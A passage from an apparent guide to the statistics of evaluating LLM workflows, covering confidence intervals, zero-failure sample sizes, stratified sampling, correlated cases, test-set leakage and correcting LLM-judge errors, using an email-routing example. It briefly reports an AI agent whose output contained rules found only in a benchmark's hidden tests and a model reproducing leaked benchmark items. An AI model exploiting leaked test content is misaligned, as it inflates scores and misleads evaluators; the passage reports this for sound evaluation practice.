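| Wilson | Keeps each possible pass rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the score | 86.5% to 98.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | Uses exact probabilities, leaving out rates that make a result this high or this low less than 2.5% likely | 86.3% to 99.5% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | Starts with all pass rates equally likely and updates on the results | 86.5% to 98.8% |

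A pass rate of 101.4% is impossible, but the error in the lower limit is more damaging. The normal approximation suggests that the workflow fails at most 9.4% of the time, whereas the other methods put the maximum at 13 or 14%.

Bowyer and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulating evaluations with known true pass rates. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 simulated evaluations, and they repeated this process five times. They then counted how often each method's 95% range contained the true rate, which should happen 95% of the time. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's range contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. The bootstrap, which resamples the results thousands of times to see how much the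 score varies, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson and Bayesian ranges came close to 95% at every size.

The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all possible pass rates, and the normal approximation is least accurate when the pass rate is near 100%. If a workflow's true pass rate is 98%, all 50 tests will pass in 36% of evaluations. The error bar then has zero width and misses the true rate, so the "95%" range contains it only about 64% of the time.

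The simulation also favors the Bayesian method somewhat, because it drew the true pass rates from the same uniform distribution that the method starts from. Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, and the Bayesian ranges generally still did at least as well as the normal ones. Arawjo, whose simulations covered samples under 100, likewise warns against the bootstrap.

The remaining methods differ little, and the choice depends on the job. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends Wilson or Bayesian ranges and considers Clopper–Pearson too wide. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) prefers Agresti–Coull and considers Clopper–Pearson's extra width a modest drawback. It also found a weakness in Wilson, whose coverage dropped to 89% with 11 cases and a true pass rate of 95%.

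Wilson is fine for reporting a score, but Clopper–Pearson is safer for checking a limit because it gives at least the stated confidence at every true failure rate. It also underlies the zero-failure formula and the acceptance plans. A one-sided Wilson bound would let the team claim a failure rate below 5% after 52 clean cases instead of 59, but a workflow that fails 5% of the time completes 52 clean cases 6.9% of the time, which is more than the 5% allowed at 95% confidence.

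Someone checking a limit with 95% confidence should use the one-sided 95% bound, because the lower end of a two-sided 95% range for the pass rate is a 97.5% one-sided bound. For 48 passes out of 50, the one-sided 95% bound on the failure rate is 12.1%, while the two-sided range gives an upper bound of 13.7%.

### What prior belief adds

A Bayesian range has the advantage that, unlike the others, it describes the workflow at hand. Given a starting belief, called the prior, and the results, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside the range. However, somebody has to choose the prior.

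With few tests, that choice can matter more than the results. Suppose all 50 test emails pass, and three colleagues calculate the failure rate they are 95% sure the workflow stays below.

- The first starts with every failure rate equally likely and gets 5.7%, almost the same as the zero-failure formula.
- The second treats 100 clean results from last year's version as if they came from this one, and gets 2.0%.
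- The third expects a failure rate of about 10%, holds that view with the weight of 20 earlier cases, and gets 6.7%.

After 1,000 clean emails, all three figures are below 0.5%. The second colleague's confidence is justified only if the new version behaves like the old one, which the 50 tests can't establish.

A prior can come from data instead of opinion. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) ran six GPT models ten times each on 50 questions, then used those records to estimate where five other models belonged in the ranking. With twenty questions, each model's most likely place had a probability of at least 65%. With ten, the probability for DeepSeek-R1 was below 50%. Knowing which questions separate strong models from weak ones makes a small test more informative. But the method only ranks models, and even the top-ranked model may misfile too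 many emails.

A developer's track record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a development method that has met its target in all n projects so far. If nothing was known about the method beforehand, the probability that it will meet its target in the next project is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). A consultant whose nine previous inbox workflows all stayed within their limits has about a 91% chance of repeating that with the tenth, assuming it is the same kind of job.

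### Starting with 20 to 50 cases

Practitioners usually recommend starting with far fewer cases than these formulas require. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) calls 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures "a great start" and warns against putting off evals in the belief that hundreds are needed. AI Evals FAQ's *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025) suggests spending half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change.

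This is consistent with the arithmetic because the purpose is different. Someone looking for faults needs to see each common fault at least once, and a small sample works well for that.

| Share of emails a fault affects | Chance of seeing it in 20 cases | In 50 cases | In 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

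If the prompt still lists the queue that closed in March, and one email in ten should now go somewhere else, 20 cases will very probably reveal it. Anthropic also argues that early changes to a system tend to have large effects, which small samples can detect, and that a mature system may need a larger and harder set. (Comparing two versions takes calculations of its own.)

In more recent advice from the same FAQ, *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend reviewing at least 100 records of real use. They advise reviewing the first 30 without help from an AI agent, and continuing until new records stop revealing new kinds of failure. The table supports this higher number, since going from 50 cases to 100 raises the chance of catching a 1% fault from 39% to 63%.

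A reviewer can use the stopping rule to decide when reading more records is no longer worthwhile, but it doesn't show that few failures remain. Thirty records in a row with no new kind of failure are still compatible with undiscovered faults that together affect 9.5% of emails. Even that figure is optimistic, because stopping at the first such run favors runs that missed faults by chance.

A starter set can't be used to certify a failure rate either. It is too small, since a workflow that passes 50 random cases could still have a failure rate as high as 5.8%. Also, 50 emails that the workflow once got wrong are not a random sample of the inbox, so no formula can turn their results into a failure rate, even if all 50 now pass. The supplier should keep that set for finding faults and draw a fresh random sample to test against the 1.2% limit.

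### Where counting stops working

When failures are rare, an unacceptable system can get through even a large test without a failure. Kaur calls this false certification and calculates how often it happens. Each figure below is the chance that a system with the stated failure rate produces no failures.

| True failure rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
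| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur then checked the sizes of eight widely used safety test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven have at least the 299 cases needed to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would answer all 313 of StrongREJECT's prompts without a harmful answer 73% of the time.

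The audit uses only the number of prompts and assumed harm rates, so it doesn't rank the suites by quality. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts, for example, check whether a model refuses harmless requests. The audit does show that the same clean result can be good evidence about a common harm and almost none about a rare one.

Kaur turns this into a formula for the lowest failure rate that a clean test can say anything useful about:

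lowest rate ≈ −ln(threshold) ÷ (largest affordable number of tests × (1 − r))

The threshold is the likelihood ratio from Kaur's approval rule, and r is the acceptable failure rate as a fraction of the unacceptable one, usually a half. Suppose the supplier can write and grade 2,000 test messages about gas, and wants a run with no failures to cut the odds of a bad workflow by a factor of 100. The lowest unacceptable failure rate they can test for is then 4.6 ÷ (2,000 × 0.5), or about 0.46%. The target of one missed gas message in 1,000, or 0.1%, is well below that.

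This test is stricter than the zero-failure formula, which would put an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate after 2,000 cases without a failure. It needs about twice as many cases for the same threshold because it has to distinguish a bad system from one that fails half as often. Under either formula, 2,000 messages are too few for the supplier to show a failure rate as low as one in 1,000.

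The rate of concern also determines how to interpret a single failure. If one email in 520 goes to the wrong queue and the supplier is worried about a 1% failure rate, the result is reassuring, because a workflow with that rate would have produced about five failures. If the supplier is worried about a rate of one in 1,000, the same failure makes the unacceptable rate more likely. Rejecting a workflow after any failure therefore suits gas messages much better than meter readings.

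Kaur argues that below the lowest rate, testers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Three decades earlier, the safety engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about ten billion hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take 1,141,550 years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

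A limit of one failure per billion hours isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini point out that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has roughly a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. A limit can therefore be sensible even when it is impossible to verify by testing.

They also give a simple way to judge a perfect record. Someone who starts with no useful beliefs about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect a 50:50 chance that it runs for another 1,000 without failing. Similarly, if the workflow sends 249 test emails to the right queue without an error, there is about an even chance that it will do the same with the next 249. The inbox receives that many emails in less than a day.

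Butler and Finelli allow an exception that fits the supplier. A flight computer handles ten inputs a second, so testing it can't go much faster than using it. A system that receives one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second could meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after 16 days of tests. Gas messages arrive about once a week, and a model can sort one in seconds, so a computer can run 2,995 of them in an afternoon. The hard part is writing 2,995 messages that are realistic and different from one another, since near-copies add little information. Somebody also has to check each result.

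Multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards seems to reduce the number of test messages the supplier needs from 2,995 to 99. Suppose the model and an improved version of the phrase filter each catch all 99 messages. Each then has a miss rate below 3%, and 3% of 3% is 0.09%, just inside the target.

The multiplication again requires the two kinds of miss to be unrelated, and Butler and Finelli explain why tests of this size can't show that. To confirm that two safeguards rarely fail together, testers have to look for joint failures directly, which takes as many cases as testing the combined system. They also review an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of one program each ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than chance would allow. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens because some inputs are hard for everyone. The "eggy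 smell" message may be hard for both the filter and the model.

Proving how code behaves for some inputs can reduce the number of tests needed. Ray and Thakkar combine random tests with a program that analyses code and proves its behaviour for whole groups of inputs. In their worked example, one proof covers 99.43% of expected inputs, so all the tests can be drawn from the remaining 0.57%, where each is 176 times as informative as a test drawn from all inputs. On programs whose failures were rare but concentrated in one area, their method needed up to 100 times fewer runs.

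Their tool can't analyse a language model, but it can analyse the filter, which is ordinary code. The team can prove that any email containing one of the listed phrases goes to emergency staff, whatever the model outputs. If those phrases appear in 80% of gas messages, the model only has to handle the other 20%, and it could miss one in 200 of those and still meet the target of one in 1,000 overall. Showing this takes 598 test messages without the listed phrases and with no misses. The 80% is an estimate, though, and if the true share is 60%, the number of cases needed roughly doubles to 1,197.

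## Choosing test cases that represent real use

The counts in the previous section hold only if the test cases are a random sample of what the workflow will receive. A program can draw that sample in seconds, but it takes longer to decide what to draw from and how to cover the emails that a random sample will probably miss.

### Drawing the sample

The team first writes down which inputs the workflow has to handle. Engineers of automated vehicles call this the operational design domain. For the inbox, the team has to decide whether the workflow should handle emails in Welsh, photographs of meters sent without text, long forwarded threads and spam. Customers will still send the kinds of email the team rules out, so those emails need a route to a person that doesn't depend on the model.

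Next, a program picks 299 of the 16,000 emails from the last eight weeks, enough to rule out a 1% failure rate if all of them pass. The team removes names and account numbers but leaves the spelling mistakes and the rambling.

The team then divides the emails by type. The supplier's records show which queue finally answered each one, so nobody has to read all 16,000. Suppose 2% are about power cuts. The random sample will contain about six of these, and if all six pass, the failure rate for power-cut emails could still be as high as 39%. Only one email in 2,000 is about gas, so there is an 86% chance that the sample will contain none of these.

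To show that the 1.2% limit holds for power cuts alone, the team needs 249 clean power-cut emails. It can pick them directly from the power-cut queue instead of drawing about 12,450 emails at random to find that many. Dividing the inputs into types and sampling each type separately is called stratified sampling.

An average can hide a group that the system serves badly. Wiesbrock gives the example of a railway system that may miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. Suppose it misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and two in 100 million dark-skinned people. If the two groups are equally common, the average miss rate roughly meets the limit, but the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. Wiesbrock concludes that the tester has to prove that the system meets the limit for each group separately.

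### Reweighting the results

Over-sampling a type makes the raw score unrepresentative of the whole inbox. To correct it, the team multiplies each type's failure rate by that type's share of real traffic and adds the results.

| Type | Share of traffic | Cases | Failures | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts | 2% | 150 | 9 | 6.0% | 0.12% |
| Everything else | 98% | 250 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.78% |
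| Whole inbox | 100% | 400 | 11 | 2.75% (raw) | 0.90% (reweighted) |

The raw figure is more than twice the manager's limit. The reweighted figure, 0.90%, is within the limit, but it is only an estimate. With two failures in 250, the upper bound for "everything else" is about 2.5%. The 6% failure rate for power cuts is the more useful finding, because six power-cut emails in a random sample would have shown no failures 69% of the time.

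An office can avoid most of this arithmetic by using its whole random sample, and no other cases, to check the overall limit. It can add a separate set of cases for each type that staff are worried about.

Dividing by type can also make the overall estimate more precise. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) explains that scores vary both within and between types, and that stratified sampling removes the variation between types from the estimate's error. In the table above, though, that variation is less than 1% of the total, because nearly every email passes whatever its type. The supplier should stratify to learn about power cuts, and expect little extra precision overall.

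Another option is to over-sample emails the model seems unsure about. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared seven sampling methods on DistilBERT, a small, older language model that judged whether film reviews were positive. In 200 cases, simple random sampling found 16 to 23 failures, while a method that picked doubtful cases more often found 68 to 85. But simple random sampling was among the best methods for estimating accuracy.

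One sample can do both jobs if the tester corrects for uneven selection, so that an email with three times the usual chance of being picked counts for a third as much. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined this correction with dividing cases by type. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, where the model was wrong 1% of the time, the estimate's average squared error was about a ninth of that from random sampling. On credit-default data, it was lower by a factor of only about 1.4. The method works best when the model is less confident about the cases it gets wrong, which the supplier would have to check first.

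### When the mix of cases changes

A system's score depends partly on the mix of test cases. Wiesbrock imagines an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, sold with a promise of 90% accuracy. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, accuracy is 90.7%.

The inbox has the same problem in bad weather. If a January storm raises the share of emails about power cuts from 2% to 15%, the failure rates in the table give an overall failure rate of 1.6%. That is above the manager's limit, even though nobody has changed the workflow.

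Wiesbrock proposes sampling test cases from a probability model of the operating conditions. The tester lists the conditions that can vary, estimates how common each value is, and describes how the conditions affect each other (storms are more likely in winter, for example). Software calculates the probability of each combination and draws test cases accordingly, and someone then finds or creates an input to match each case. The tester keeps dividing the conditions into narrower classes until all the cases within a class seem about equally likely to fail. The tester can also use the model to reweight old test results, but then has to recalculate how much confidence they support.

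The method's weak point is its reliance on estimated frequencies, although Wiesbrock reports that even rough estimates worked better than covering combinations evenly. It suits a train, which has to cope with rare conditions that nobody can sample on demand, whereas the supplier can include emails from last winter.

### Before there is any traffic

A team launching a new service has no past requests to sample. A language model can write test cases quickly, but they can differ greatly from real use, as Kucia and Gawlik (2026) show in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*. They tested a chatbot for a university faculty in Warsaw. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' averaged 6.8, with some as short as "Timetable?"

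Only 165 of the students' questions could be matched to a single fixed page. For these, the chatbot's search component put the right page among its top five results 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 82 to 90% for the generated questions. Returning the same five popular pages every time would have done as well on those 165. The other 157, or 49% of the students' questions, couldn't be scored this way because they needed live or personal information or were too vague. The generated set contained no such questions, so it couldn't test whether the chatbot would pass a question on to a person when it should.

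The students were filling in a survey, which may have made them write more briefly than usual, and the study used only one generator on its default settings. Still, *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also found that real search queries were shorter than synthetic ones, and that systems based on language models scored higher when a language model judged the results. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions from intended users before launch and comparing them with the generated ones, which seems well worth the effort.

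Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that a test set made only of polished expert questions will miss important failures. They use real questions for their messy phrasing, expert-written questions for situations that real ones rarely cover, and synthetic questions to fill gaps and make matched pairs for comparison.

The supplier needs all three sources of test cases for gas messages. Two years of email should contain about 100 real ones. Staff who answer the emergency line can write more, because they know how people describe a leak without using the word "gas", and a model can produce variations on those. The failure rate on the staff-written and model-generated messages applies to real messages only to the extent that they are similar.

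Ready-made test sets have the same limitation. Kaur found that two safety suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, differed from ordinary chatbot queries by about the same amount whether similarity was measured by shared words or by a neural network's representation of meaning. The two suites also differed from each other about as much as from the real queries, so a good result on both doesn't show that a model is safe in everyday use. Kaur compared the suites only with ordinary use. They may closely resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

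IMDA suggests, as a rule of thumb, at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Those numbers are reasonable for covering a topic, but even 200 cases with no failures leave an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate. IMDA also suggests expanding a small set of real examples into a larger synthetic one, which produces closely related cases.

### Related cases count for less

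Suppose the supplier has 60 gas messages written by people, none containing the filter's listed phrases, and a model turns each into ten versions. That makes 600 messages, just over the 598 it needs to rule out a miss rate of one in 200. But a workflow that misses one message about an eggy smell will probably miss other versions of it. The standard correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

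Here m is the number of cases in each family, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a family are. ρ is 0 if those results are unrelated and 1 if the cases in each family all pass or all fail. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would give as much information.

| ρ | Design effect for families of ten | Effective size of 600 cases |
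|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 109 |
| 1 | 10 | 60 |

Even a weak resemblance nearly halves the effective sample size. The team can't calculate ρ from a run with no failures, because it needs failures to see whether they cluster. Kaur adds that the effective sample size is an approximation, so testers shouldn't put it into the exact formula for an upper bound. A cautious alternative is to count families instead of messages. If all 60 families pass, the upper bound is 4.9%, about ten times the rate the supplier wanted to rule out.

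Real emails can be related too. If 150 power-cut emails all come from three storms, they may repeat the same place names and complaints. The team should spread its sample over as many separate power cuts as it can.

### Running the same case again

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so testers often run each case several times. Five runs of one email are a family of five, usually with a high ρ, so they don't count as five separate cases. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, has 225 scenarios and 6,750 runs. Treating each run as a separate case would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

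Repeating the same test case soon stops helping, because the effective sample size from one case can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between repeated results. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the error bar by only 14% for the median model. Zhou and colleagues recommend doing two or three runs to measure how much results vary and using the rest of the budget for new problems. They tested at a fairly low randomness setting, and repetition could help more at a higher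 one.

Repeated runs are useful when a single miss could be grave. If the workflow misfiles a particular gas message one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of not revealing the problem, compared with 33% for five runs. Repeated runs also make sense when new cases are expensive. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, the best number of runs per case is roughly 0.53 × √(cost of a new case ÷ cost of a run). If a realistic gas message costs 100 times as much to write as to run, the best number is about five.

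Testers who repeat runs should report whether they counted prompts or responses. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a model from 2023. Anthropic reported that four of 328 held-out prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a reference refusal, which gives a 95% range of 0.33 to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful, which is the figure that matters to users because they receive responses. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, anywhere from four to 20 responses could have been harmful.

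### How a set wears out

Each time the team adjusts its prompt after looking at the results on a test set, that set becomes weaker evidence. The version with the best score has usually had some luck with those cases, so its score overstates how well it will do on new ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this the winner's curse in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. If the team tries 20 prompts on the same 50 emails, each with a true failure rate of 5% and unrelated errors, there is an 80% chance that at least one prompt gets a perfect score.

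Small sets can also hide real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each scored 16 out of 24 on the tuning set but differed by more than eight percentage points on 120 held-out cases.

Researchers have found that reusing a test set does less damage than theory predicts. When new versions of the test sets for two image benchmarks were built, accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), this was largely because the new images differed from the old ones, not because researchers had overused the old sets. This is only partly reassuring for an office, because CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and luck affects results much more with a set of 50 emails.

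*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists signs of wear in a test set, such as good test scores alongside poor results in use, and failures on reworded versions of cases that passed. Poor results in use can also come from a change in the mix of emails. To find out which is the cause, the team can test the workflow on new emails from the same eight weeks as the original set. If the score is clearly lower on those too, the cause is more likely to be tuning to the original test cases.

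Test cases can also leak into a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a public model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, that answered a test question and then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. Researchers recovered 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, this way. When they marked every leaked question wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85 to 69, and it dropped from first to last among four models. That correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them.

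Leakage has less obvious signs too. One AI agent's output included rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden tests. Two agents scored 13 and 16 points lower on slightly altered tasks, although tuning towards the benchmark could also have caused that drop. The supplier's private emails are less exposed than a public benchmark, as long as the supplier doesn't publish them or send them to a service that trains on customer data. Someone is more likely to leak them accidentally by pasting test emails into the prompt as examples.

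### Keeping a set back

The remedy for both problems is a set of cases that nobody uses for tuning. For the inbox, the rule could be:

1. Before anyone adjusts the prompt, split the random sample into a working set and a held-back set, with related emails on the same side. The held-back set must be large enough for the acceptance plan.
2. Give the held-back set to someone outside the project team, who runs it only on a version the team is ready to launch.
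3. Tell the team only whether that version passed.
4. If anyone on the team sees a held-back email, move it to the working set and draw a new one.

The third step limits how much the team can learn about the set, but repeated attempts still give a bad version more chances to pass. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (2026) therefore combines pass-or-fail feedback with an error budget, which divides the permitted risk of a wrong approval among all possible sequences of decisions. If the supplier stops at the first pass, it tries again only when every earlier attempt has failed, so it can divide the risk by the number of attempts. With up to four attempts on the same set, each is allowed a 1.25% risk instead of the 5% allowed for a single attempt, and each needs 363 clean emails instead of 249.

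Drawing a fresh set for each attempt may be simpler, since the inbox receives 2,000 emails a week and grading 249 takes about four hours. But the attempts still have to share the error budget, and the team can't compare versions on the same emails. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep about 65% of their cases fixed and refresh the rest, lock the fixed part before each run, and publish none of them. If a new version does worse on the fixed part, the workflow has probably got worse. If it does worse only on the fresh part, the emails may have changed, or the team may have tuned the workflow to the fixed cases.

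## Grading the outputs and allowing for grading errors

The calculations so far assume that every grade is correct, but a grader will sometimes pass a bad output or fail a good one. When failures are rare, these wrong grades can easily outnumber the real failures.

### Choosing a grader

A program is the best grader when there is a right answer to compare with. It can check the workflow's choice of queue against the supplier's records in seconds. It can also check test messages about gas, because whoever writes them knows where they should go. Husain and Shankar advise testing each condition in such a check on outputs that should pass and outputs that should fail. Someone should also spot-check the records. If a colleague in billing answers a misfiled email instead of moving it, the record will wrongly show billing as the right queue.

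Summaries are harder to grade. A program can flag an amount of money that isn't in the email, but it can't detect that "Customer asks about latest bill" leaves out a cancelled direct debit. Somebody has to read both the email and the summary. At three minutes per summary, a trained person needs 15 hours to grade 300.

A language model used as a grader is usually called a judge. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts the price of a human judgement at $5 and a model's at a cent or less. A judge's reliability depends on the task. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better in only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) found that three judges were a reasonable substitute for people in checking whether an explanation of a software failure covered the cause and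 what to do about it. The judges were more lenient than people on brevity, passing about 90% of the explanations. That study used only 24 explanations, but it suggests using a judge to check whether a summary omits a request rather than whether it reads well.

### Writing a pass rule

If the only instruction is "Is this summary good?", each grader has to decide what "good" means. For the inbox, a short procedure works better:

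1. Read only the summary and write down what you would do next.
2. Read the email and write down what you would do now.
3. Fail the summary if the difference would matter to the customer.

A few borderline examples help too. A summary that leaves out the customer's thanks passes, while one that leaves out a moving date fails.

Grading each output as pass or fail is usually enough. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4 marked answers out of ten, but a comparison with human scores showed that its marks distinguished only three levels of quality.

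To find out whether the rule is clear, two people grade the same summaries without seeing each other's grades. Suppose they grade 100, chosen to include plenty of doubtful ones. Both fail 6, both pass 86, and they disagree on 8. One grader fails 11 in total and the other fails 9. They agree on 92%, but two people who failed summaries at random at those rates would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

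kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is about 0.56, below the 0.6 above which agreement is commonly called "substantial". In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two people grading answers to legal questions reached 0.88, but they had the official answers to refer to. The supplier's graders should discuss their eight disagreements, rewrite the rule and grade a fresh set of summaries. If people can't reach substantial agreement, Arawjo advises against using a judge.

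### What a judge's mistakes do to the result

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it catches, and its specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes. (Some papers use the terms the other way round. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, define sensitivity as the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.)

Suppose 2% of summaries are misleading, and a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 1,000 summaries, 20 are misleading, and the judge flags 18 of them. It also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 good ones. In total it flags 67 summaries, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate. Nearly three-quarters of those flags are false alarms.

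This judge grades 94.9% of outputs correctly, whereas one that passed everything would grade 98% correctly but miss every bad output. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend, in *Balanced Accuracy*, choosing judges by the average of their sensitivity and specificity.

Real judges can be worse. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* matched human grades on 88% of answers. The published counts imply that it caught 97% of the wrong answers but passed only 85% of the right ones, partly because it rejected correct answers that lacked detail. It put the failure rate at 37.9%, while people put it at 28%. With the same error rates on the supplier's summaries, it would report a failure rate of nearly 17% instead of 2%.

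*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures that the company's judges had flagged and did not confirm 94% of them. The pass rate for factual accuracy also fell from 97% to 11% in a day when a vendor upgraded the model behind one judge, though the product's accuracy hadn't dropped.

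The team rewrote its rules so that only clear failures counted, and chose the judge model separately for each kind of failure. For most kinds, it also required several runs of the judge to agree before counting a failure. On 2,482 test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share of flags that were real failures rose from 0.6% to 49%. The team tuned its judges on those cases, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

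Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but can let real failures through. The team therefore also tested the judges on 570 invented severe failures, and the judges caught every one. Some judges were tested on very few of these cases, though, and a judge that caught 12 out of 12 could still have a sensitivity as low as 73.5%.

Combining grades from different models may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median grade from three language models was never more accurate than the best single judge, though the researchers picked that judge using the same data, which favored it. The judges tended to be wrong about the same items.

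Missed failures also weaken a clean result. If a judge flags nothing in 299 random cases, the upper bound on the rate of failures it can catch is 1%. If it catches only 80% of failures, the bound on the true rate is 1% ÷ 0.8, or 1.25%, and the team needs 373 clean cases to lower it to 1%. If the 80% estimate comes from catching 40 of 50 known failures, the true share caught could be as low as 68%, which raises the bound for 299 cases to about 1.5%. A judge with 95% specificity wrongly flags about 5% of good outputs, so it would almost never pass all 299 cases, and a person would have to recheck its flags.

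### Correcting the failure rate

If the team knows how often the judge is wrong, it can work backwards to the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the judge above, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.017 ÷ 0.85, or 2%. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends almost entirely on the judge's specificity. False alarms account for about 5 of the 6.7 percentage points, so a small error in estimating them changes the corrected rate a lot. If the team estimates specificity at 96%, the corrected rate is 3.1%. At 94% it is 0.8%, and at 93% it is below zero. To estimate specificity to within one point, the team needs about 1,800 good summaries graded by people. Grading that many would already give the failure rate to within about 0.6 points,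 without using a judge.

The formula is also unstable when the judge is poor, because its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, gets close to zero. Dividing by 0.2, for example, turns an error of one point into five. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the denominator can also depend on which model wrote the answers. For one judge marking biology questions, it was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. Using one model's correction for both can make the better model look worse. The supplier should measure the judge's errors again whenever it changes the model that writes the summaries.

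### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference, the judge grades every case and people grade a small random sample of them. The difference between the two sets of grades on that sample is used to correct the judge's overall rate, without estimating sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose the supplier has 2,000 summaries. People grade a random 300 and fail 6 (2.0%), while the judge fails 21 of the same 300 (7.0%). The judge also fails 114 of the other 1,700 (6.7%). Its failure rate was five points higher than people's on the summaries both graded, so the estimated failure rate is 6.7% − 5.0%, or 1.7%.

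A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adjusts it by only part of the judge's evidence:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other cases − judge's rate on the human-graded cases)

The weight λ (lambda) is larger when the judge's grades track the human ones closely. In this example it is about 0.23, so the estimate is 2.0% + 0.23 × (6.7% − 7.0%), or 1.9%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the error of each method. The table applies them to the same judge and the same 300 human grades. Each figure is one standard error, in percentage points.

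| Method | True failure rate 2% | True failure rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades only | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 1.7 | 2.0 |
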